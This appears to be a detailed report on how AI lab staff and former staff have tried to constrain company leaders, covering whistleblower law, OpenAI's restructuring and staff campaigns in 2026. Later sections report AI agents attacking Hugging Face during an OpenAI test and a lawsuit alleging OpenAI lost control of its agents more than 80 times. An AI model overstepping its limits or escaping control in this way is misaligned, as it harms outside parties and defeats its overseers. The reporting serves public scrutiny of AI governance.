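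Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

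Another proposal in Congress could weaken California's protections for AI employees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a draft that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. One sponsor's office said the draft would replace state frontier safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. Whether SB 53's protection for employees would survive depends on the final wording. The sponsors have included their own whistleblower protection, so staff might end up with broader or narrower rights.

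The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including, since August 2026, breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. But most frontier researchers work in California. They can send reports to the AI Office, but European employment law will do little for them if their American employers dismiss them. DeepMind's London staff also fall outside the directive because Britain has left the EU.

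### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

A formal right to speak may not be enough to make people speak. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what encouraged or deterred whistleblowers in other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about it.

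At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, though at least a third also had a grudge. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% damaged their careers. The ranges allow for cases where the facts were unclear. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. If AI staff behave similarly, they will trust a channel that ends with the company's own managers only for a while.

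All of these people eventually got results, so the study can't show why some reports succeed while managers bury others. The cases are also famous and mostly American, and none involves an AI company. Beri and Baker acknowledge that fame probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, since reporters prefer stories that name the whistleblower. The same bias may inflate the figures for retaliation, because a whistleblower who loses her job is more newsworthy than one whose managers respond politely. Several named signatories of the right-to-warn letter have done well. William Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton runs a research centre. But those who feared for their careers may have been among the six who signed anonymously.

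Beri and Baker want a government office to receive reports about AI, with enough staff to investigate them. It would accept anonymous submissions and advise people who aren't sure what they have seen. They would also pay whistleblowers a share of any fine. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and they suggest more for AI because researchers have so much to lose. Under current law the reward would still be small. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo thought he was giving up. There would be no fine to share if the danger was legal, and the signatories had already complained that whistleblower law doesn't cover legal dangers. The federal bill offers no rewards.

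### Speaking about leaders and stopping them

OpenAI's former staff won the freedom to criticise it less than two weeks after Kokotajlo's comment. That freedom is fairly secure, since OpenAI would find it hard to take back each person's written release. Newer staff depend on whatever exit papers OpenAI uses when they leave. The legal site Lawfare observed, in a passage AIWI quotes, that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such agreements. SB 53 now forbids contracts that would stop the employees it covers from making protected reports, but it doesn't ban non-disparagement agreements in general.

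OpenAI's retreat left its confidentiality agreements in place, and these restrict sharing company information rather than criticizing the company. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, the invented company, sees from the logs that the chief executive has been using the unrestricted model to collect damaging information about the company's directors. After resigning, the engineer can tell a newspaper that the chief executive is untrustworthy, but she can't safely hand over the logs. The company can then call her disgruntled, and readers have no way to tell who is right. If she can instead send the logs to outside directors who have the power to dismiss the chief executive, they could do so on evidence they might otherwise never have heard about.

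The possibility of such a report may also deter an executive whose plans depend on several people keeping quiet, at least while people still do enough of the work to notice them.

A public accusation can also leave a company's leadership unchanged. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, gave a declaration to a federal court in Musk's lawsuit. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that Altman "was a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of OpenAI's practices, apparently including the exit agreements. OpenAI's directors had the power to investigate and, if they agreed with Markov, to dismiss Altman. Markov could not make them do either, and Altman is still chief executive.

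## Former employees and the restructuring of OpenAI

Markov's declaration was part of a wider effort. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders set out to end the nonprofit board's control of the business, and the following April former employees asked a federal court and two state attorneys general to help stop them. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors, and since October 2025 the states have had written terms they can enforce. No other case in which AI researchers publicly took part has ended with firmer limits on a company's leaders. It is less certain how much the former employees contributed, and they had already left OpenAI, so they could not threaten to resign.

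### The structure OpenAI wanted to leave

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter signed by former employees and outside experts, uses OpenAI's own documents to describe the subsidiary's rules. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit would also own any AGI the company built. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake as a result. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first, and to help it.

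The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the public, and public officials could hold them to it. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. The board could dismiss OpenAI's executives, as it briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, and was itself accountable to these two elected officials.

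In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would get shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have no more control over the company's AI than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI said investors wanted a simpler structure. In recent funding rounds they had insisted on conditions such as the right to withdraw their money with interest if the company failed to simplify.

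OpenAI gave another reason for restructuring in a court filing that the letter quotes. It said its existing structure made it harder to attract and keep highly skilled staff, because every significant competitor could offer them conventional shares. If that was true, researchers' choices of employer were helping to remove a limit on OpenAI's leaders. The company may have exaggerated the problem, since SignalFire's 2025 figures show it hiring about two engineers for each one it lost. But the success of Meta's enormous pay offers that summer is consistent with OpenAI's account of what most recruits want.

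### What the former employees asked for

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer for the right-to-warn group, asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI to accept a brief from 12 former employees. The 12 included Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, as well as Krueger and Markov. They wanted the nonprofit to stay in control, and wrote that agreeing to give up that role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

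The 12 former employees' most distinctive evidence was about recruitment. Neowin's *Former OpenAI employees back Elon Musk's lawsuit over company restructure* reported that the nonprofit structure was a key reason they and many others had joined, and The Decoder reported their view that it had been essential for attracting people who cared about safety. Their account and OpenAI's filing could both be true, since safety researchers may have joined because of the nonprofit while other engineers stayed away because of the unusual shares. If OpenAI needed more of those engineers, it could still gain by dropping the structure, even if that meant breaking an understanding with the safety researchers. The 12 were also recalling their reasons years later, in a dispute where those reasons helped their case.

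The judge refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage.

The open letter, dated 17 April, was addressed to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Ten former employees signed it, including five of the 12 behind the brief. So did Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, two Nobel Prize-winning economists and several law professors. The signatories asked the attorneys general to question OpenAI about its reasons, stop the plan, remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and ensure that the board had its own staff, budget and information.

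The letter used surprisingly little inside information. It relied mainly on public statements by OpenAI's leaders, such as Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that the company's structure "ensures it remains focused" on its mission. An email in which Altman first proposed the nonprofit came from Musk's lawsuit. Former employees could tell officials which old promises had mattered inside the company, but a diligent lawyer could have found most of the documents.

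The signatories' most useful argument was that OpenAI had explained why investors disliked the cap on profits, but not why removing the cap also meant removing the nonprofit's control. OpenAI could remove the cap and still leave the nonprofit's board in charge. The final deal did roughly this, although the signatories had wanted to keep the cap too.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The announcement came 24 days after the brief and 18 days after the date of the letter, but the attorneys general had begun their inquiries much earlier. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, and Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had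 been investigating for a year and a half.

It was not clear what control would mean in practice. A week later the letter's organisers told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had published too few details to judge it. On 15 May OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta to defend the plan. In their letter, OpenAI (2025) denied that it had broken a charitable trust and complained that its critics' legal arguments echoed those of competitors who wanted it to fail. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter that obtained the lawyers' letter, concluded that the company most feared anything that slowed its fundraising. If so, the attorneys general had considerable leverage, since they could still block the restructuring and even a long delay would be expensive.

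### What the states obtained

In October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan. The main differences are as follows.

| | From 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
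| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise the two are balanced |
| Profits above the cap | Go to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No cap; the nonprofit has a 26% stake and may receive more shares |
| Control of AGI | Nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |
| Promise to stop and assist | In the charter | Not mentioned | In the charter, which the company has adopted |

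Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The board has these powers for as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of stock, which only that board can decide to give up. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

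The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures, including a halt to a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI had once said the committee shared this power with the full board. California's terms give it to the committee and require the company to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, still Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.

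The terms do not mention the chief executive, so they limit Altman only through these bodies. If the committee halted a model and he released it anyway, the nonprofit could enforce its contract with the company or appoint new directors who would dismiss him. If the nonprofit's directors did nothing, Bonta could sue over the agreement or over the directors' duty to the mission. A court in San Francisco would hear a dispute about the agreement. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent, so OpenAI's leaders cannot withdraw these terms alone, whereas Google's leaders could withdraw its weapons pledge and Anthropic's could withdraw its promise to pause. But a lawsuit takes months, and the public would already have the model.

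The states have less power over later changes. OpenAI must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a material cut in the nonprofit's rights. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal. But the notice requirement doesn't let him veto the change, and he might have to go to court to stop it. The agreement sets no fines. Only the attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit are parties to it, so a former employee who sees a breach can report it to Bonta, but he decides whether to act.

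### How strong the terms are

OpenAI says its mission still governs the company. When it announced the revised plan, it said the business would "continue to be overseen and controlled" by the nonprofit. Its chair, Bret Taylor, called the arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. That fairly describes who appoints directors, but the nonprofit has given up its control of the whole business and its right to own any AGI.

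Critics quoted in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the deal had many gaps. The letter's organisers were more positive. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who signed it, called the nonprofit's loss of exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss", but thought the attorneys general had won major concessions on safety and oversight, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* (2025).

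The most serious weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026), a critical review of the agreement's first year, counted 11 directors of the nonprofit, nine of whom were also directors of the company. If the nonprofit decides by simple majority, it can replace the company's directors only if at least four of those nine vote to remove themselves or their colleagues. The company's board also decides which of its own members count as independent. Adam D'Angelo, who joined the safety committee in 2024, is one of three OpenAI leaders with personal stakes in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. The contract gives him an interest in OpenAI's growth, though a director can own such shares and still do his job well.

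The nonprofit's finances may also affect its judgement. It will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so its directors have a reason to favour speed. Other shareholders can also help to remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, a nonprofit with 26% could block a removal unless about nine-tenths of the other votes supported it.

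Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices knows exactly how far the committee's powers go, because California's terms refer to a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. Under those terms, the committee oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models, which might include an executive's private use of an unreleased model. But the only power the terms spell out is to require safety measures, and the strongest example they give, halting a release, would not prevent private use.

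### The first year under the agreement

Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best available evidence that the committee can hold up a release that managers want, though the delays may have been short and done OpenAI little harm. Not for Private Gain (2026) points out that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. Some may have come before the states' terms, since the committee has had an independent chair since 2024.

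OpenAI also appointed a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, as the agreement required. It chose Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. He would be harder to mislead about a dangerous model than most directors. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and says OpenAI probably made it for publicity after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

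That attack exposed a gap in the arrangement. The agents ran on unreleased models during a test, so a power to halt releases could not have stopped them. The committee's duty to oversee OpenAI's safety practices did cover the test, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs. According to Not for Private Gain's 2026 review, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that they did not need to stop it. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the review found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help them. Without staff, they could easily miss problems that managers do not report to them.

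On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of stonewalling Bonta's investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations.

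The suit shows that California's attorney general is willing to take OpenAI to court, which makes the threat of legal action to enforce the 2025 terms more credible. But he brought it under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have used against an AI company that had never been a nonprofit. His complaint about stonewalling also suggests that he had not learned enough from the regular meetings the agreement required.

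### Who stopped the original plan

The attorneys general are the most likely reason OpenAI changed course. They could block the restructuring, OpenAI named them at the time, and Jennings's office says the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both sides had reasons to describe it this way, since officials like to take credit and a company would rather say it listened to a regulator than that it gave in to Musk or to its own former staff. Even so, no other opponent of the plan had comparable legal power.

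Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, given it $38 million and later started a rival, xAI, sued the company in August 2024. Until a court ruled on his lawsuit, OpenAI could not be sure that its restructuring would survive. Keeping the nonprofit in control made the company easier to defend. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jurors decided he had known about OpenAI's conduct more than three years before he sued.

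The judge adopted the jury's finding two days later, so no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal note in Chinese, reports that Musk had asked for an early final judgment so that he could appeal, but had not yet received one. His competition-law claims continued. Because the verdict came a year after OpenAI's reversal, it isn't evidence of how much the lawsuit worried the company in the spring of 2025. The case helped critics by putting emails and testimony on the public record.

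Civil-society groups had complained before the former employees did. Public Citizen's *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* asked Bonta to act when OpenAI's shares implied a value of $86 billion, long before the plan of December 2024. If OpenAI no longer served its charitable purpose, the group wanted the state to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer the value of its assets to another charity. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that more than 50 Californian labour and nonprofit organisations also wrote to him about OpenAI's charitable assets. These groups made it politically harder for Bonta to let OpenAI leave the nonprofit's control for a small payment, but a large payment might have satisfied many of them. The former employees argued that no payment could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over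 a leading AI company.

Investors pushed in the opposite direction, though not very hard once they could expect the profit cap to be removed. Altman said the revised plan worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Microsoft could also have blocked the restructuring, but agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. OpenAI's leaders therefore gave up much less by keeping the nonprofit in control than the original dispute had suggested, which probably made the concession easier to win.

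Jennings's office says she had focused on keeping the nonprofit in control since her review began, six months before the brief. If so, the former employees didn't give her the idea. They may still have made her more confident that it was worth fighting for, or influenced the details. For example, the attorneys general insisted that the company adopt OpenAI's charter, and the April letter had argued at length that the charter mattered. But the states' lawyers could have read the charter themselves, and OpenAI conceded little else that only the former employees wanted. Of the letter's six main safeguards, the profit cap and the nonprofit's ownership of AGI disappeared. The promise to stop and assist survived in the charter but not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the company can probably ignore it without breaking the law. The other three, which concerned directors' duties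 and who can enforce them, survived mainly for decisions about safety.

### Whether this was labour-market pressure

The former employees who signed could not threaten to leave, and they did not organise current staff to do so. OpenAI had to bargain with officials whose consent it needed, so the number of scarce researchers it might lose mattered little. The company's own account of the labour market was an argument for ending the nonprofit's control.

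Leaving still mattered because it freed these people to speak. Several might have kept quiet if OpenAI had not released its former staff from non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign may have influenced the restructuring indirectly. Having worked at OpenAI also made them harder to dismiss than an outside campaign group. But they supplied testimony and legal argument, and a law professor or journalist who had never worked at an AI company could have provided some of it.

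The former employees were also defending a limit that already existed. OpenAI needed permission to remove it, so its opponents only had to block a change, which was easier than winning a new limit. At a company such as xAI or Meta, where no charity controls the business, former employees would have no similar official to write to.

OpenAI's critics may get another chance to object. The company reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and new investors may want the nonprofit to have less power. If the nonprofit's board agreed to reduce its rights over the company's directors, Bonta would have at least 21 days to study the proposal and decide whether to fight it. Former employees who know how the safety committee works in practice could tell him what would be lost, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

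## Pressure from researchers who stayed, in 2026

Unlike the former employees who opposed OpenAI's restructuring, current staff can threaten to leave. In 2026, employees of leading AI companies objected to military contracts, an executive's political donations and the pace of AI development. Their clearest success was over the donations. After months of complaints from staff, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withheld $25 million from a political group that opposed strict AI rules. He gave up some influence over elections but no control over OpenAI or its models.

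### Anthropic's refusal and the letter supporting it

By late February, the US Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons without human oversight. By refusing, it risked losing a $200 million contract and being labelled a supply-chain risk, according to The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede to their request". The government then applied the label, which it had mostly used for Chinese companies, according to the South Korean news report *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* (김, 2026).

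The refusal restricted the military's use of Claude but not Amodei's, and no staff campaign is known to have forced it. It may even have reduced the demand for limits on him, since researchers who had just seen him stand up to the government had less reason to want a committee that could overrule him. But Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in the same month, so the refusal was a poor guide to the company's other decisions.

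Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse the same demands together. They argued that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which could work only while neither knew the other's position. The joint approach was sensible because if both companies refused, neither would lose the business to the other. But the signatories didn't commit to doing anything if their leaders agreed to the demands, so a chief executive who wanted the contract could see that many staff disliked it but couldn't tell how many would leave over it.

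Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees had signed the letter when The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported on it. By 28 February the count was 93 from OpenAI and 573 from Google, according to Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). 김 counted 957 signatures in total by 4 March. Google's 573 were only about 0.3% of its workforce, the same share that later signed the letter against Google's own Pentagon deal. OpenAI's 93 were a larger share of its much smaller staff.

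### OpenAI signs, then revises its contract

While staff were still signing, Altman told his employees that he was working on a Pentagon contract with the same safeguards Anthropic wanted. OpenAI announced the agreement on 28 February. It allowed the military to use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had balanced this broad phrase with technical controls. It would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters, and not hand over versions without safeguards. It argued that these controls would let it check for itself whether the military crossed its red lines. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk.

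Critics pointed out that much surveillance is lawful. A government agency can, for example, buy Americans' data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. On 2 March OpenAI added terms that forbid domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the department had agreed on the changes but not formally signed them.

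Staff probably contributed to the revision. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reported that Altman announced it by publishing a memo he had first sent to employees, so he evidently thought they needed an explanation. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered". But customers were also objecting. The Decoder reported that some ChatGPT users had cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Executives could see those losses within days, while any resignations might take months.

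The additions also gave staff less than they had asked for. They had wanted their leaders to refuse together, but OpenAI signed alone. The terms forbid only intentional surveillance, so a programme that collected Americans' messages while looking for foreigners might not break them. San Antonio Observer's *OpenAI Updates Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits Negotiations Looked ‘Sloppy’* reported that critics also objected to the full contract remaining hidden. The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week only raised more questions about how far it would go to please the government.

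Employees cannot enforce any of these terms, because only OpenAI and the government are parties to the contract. The exclusion of the NSA lasts until OpenAI's leaders sign another agreement. Brown seems to have recognised the problem. TechRadar quoted him as welcoming the new language but adding that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies". He did not propose a limit on leaders, but few criticisms from employees who stayed that year came closer to asking for one.

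### Google signs its own deal

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had publicly supported Anthropic's position, and in February more than 100 of Google's AI employees wrote to him to ask for the same two restrictions. In April more than 560 employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified military work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. More than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents or senior DeepMind researchers. The employees argued that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the military could use Google's AI for surveillance or lethal weapons without anyone at Google finding out. Staff would then be unable to object, even if management had promised to listen.

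Google agreed to classified work anyway. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes Alex Turner's attempt to stop the deal from inside the company by making it internally difficult to sign. He had lunch with Dean, wrote to the chief executive when others did not respond, and drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed the draft, but Google did not evaluate it. Turner says senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed.

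Turner's framework went further than most petitions because it covered oversight of the rules as well as the rules themselves. Its failure suggests that lack of detail was not the main obstacle. Dean was among the people whose departure would have hurt Google most, and he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner asks why Dean did not take a firm stand over Google's own contract. Dean may have thought he could do more good by keeping his influence for later, the same reasoning that can keep a safety researcher from ever resigning. Sympathy from a researcher, even one who is hard to replace, puts little pressure on a company if its leaders expect him to stay.

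A Google director had already resigned in June over the contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Turner published his account in July, and Sofia Liguori left in October. Google kept the contract. The three departures were spread over five months, so Google had time to replace each person before the next one left. By contrast, the dozen people who resigned over Project Maven in 2018 did so alongside a petition signed by thousands.

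### Brockman's second $25 million

Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). They promised it another $25 million in 2026. The group opposes rules that it thinks would "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and has spent heavily against candidates who want stricter ones. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave it $50 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

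By February, when Brockman discussed his political spending with WIRED, some employees were uncomfortable with its scale. He had also given $25 million to a group supporting President Trump. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which summarises the interview, reports that he acknowledged disagreement inside the company but said there had never been consensus. He defended the donations as part of a mission bigger than any company. He could evidently tolerate his colleagues' objections at that stage.

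In May, staff took their complaints to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting, based on one employee's account, in which staff pressed Lehane to explain OpenAI's connection to the group. They were also unhappy that the company had backed an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315.

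On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had not given money to any super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group represented its views. Staff had asked for this clarification. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said that he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was glad to have something to show congressional staff.

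The statement left out some relevant facts. Lehane had given advice when the group was being set up, though OpenAI said he was no longer involved. The head of a nonprofit linked to the group had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his work, which OpenAI and the group both denied. Employees who relied on the statement could not check it, and Brockman's promise of a further $25 million still stood.

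Some staff also gave money to the other side of the political fight, so money earned at OpenAI was funding both sides. That would have been awkward for a company trying to present a single policy to lawmakers. Donating is neither exit nor voice in Hirschman's sense, since a donor can keep her job and need not persuade any manager.

By the end of September the Brockmans had backed out of the second donation. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (Marketplace, 2026). Two days after the news appeared, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) described internal Slack messages, including fears that OpenAI would lose staff to Anthropic.

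In most of the earlier cases, outsiders have to guess from the timing whether leaders worried about losing researchers. Here, people inside the company discussed the risk in writing, and Brockman gave a reason that involved his colleagues. The messages are stronger evidence if they came from executives than if they came from the donation's opponents, who may have exaggerated the risk of departures to win the argument. Even someone who feared departures may have made the decision for other reasons.

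By one account, Brockman also had his own doubts about the group. He had other reasons to reconsider. A campaign called QuitGPT was urging customers to cancel their subscriptions because of his support for Trump. On 29 September he signed a White House agreement on AI safety on OpenAI's behalf, which was hard to reconcile with funding a group that fights AI rules. But he had made the first donation and defended it in public, so any doubts probably grew while staff were complaining, and the complaints may have caused some of them. Staff pressure was probably necessary for the decision, though perhaps not sufficient. That makes it the best-documented case of researchers at an AI company influencing one of its leaders.

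The concession was also unusually easy. The donation was Brockman's own money, so withholding it left him $25 million richer and cost OpenAI nothing. If each departure of a scarce researcher loses a company $20 million, as in the earlier invented example, a small rise in departures would have been reason enough to give way. Brockman would give up much more by accepting a rule that let an outside committee block his orders.

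No one can hold him to his decision, either. OpenAI's statement leaves employees free to donate as they like, and he can give to the same group next year. In late October the group was still spending millions in at least 48 congressional races. His decision does bear indirectly on limits for company leaders, because a law is one of the few rules they cannot repeal by themselves. An executive who stops funding opponents of AI laws makes it slightly more likely that such a law will eventually apply to him.

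### Pacing the Frontier

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees across the industry published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow all of them together. So they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, though they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

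The statement eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories included staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. OpenAI is the only company with a published count. It had 394 signatories, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. That is about 30% of the total and four times the number from OpenAI who had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by the end of February.

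| Company | Some of the senior people who signed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman, chief scientist |

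These names matter because the earlier bargaining calculation depended on whether capabilities researchers would support their safety colleagues. Several people who lead development of the most powerful models were now willing to say in public that it might go too fast. But managers signed the statement too, so it was hardly a demand by staff on management. Amodei could sign it without giving up anything, and an employee who signed after her own chief scientist took no risk.

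OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the employees' request. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work and that Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. The endorsements required little of OpenAI and Anthropic because the request was addressed to the government, and both companies could go on training models as before while the government considered it.

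In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi judged the mild wording deliberate and close to the best available trade-off between what a letter can say and who will sign it. He praised the organisers for separating preparation from action and for not spelling out the full danger. The signatories' comments support him. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes two who had reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, and Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. A statement that also proposed limits on chief executives would probably have lost some of these signatories, and perhaps the chief executive who signed.

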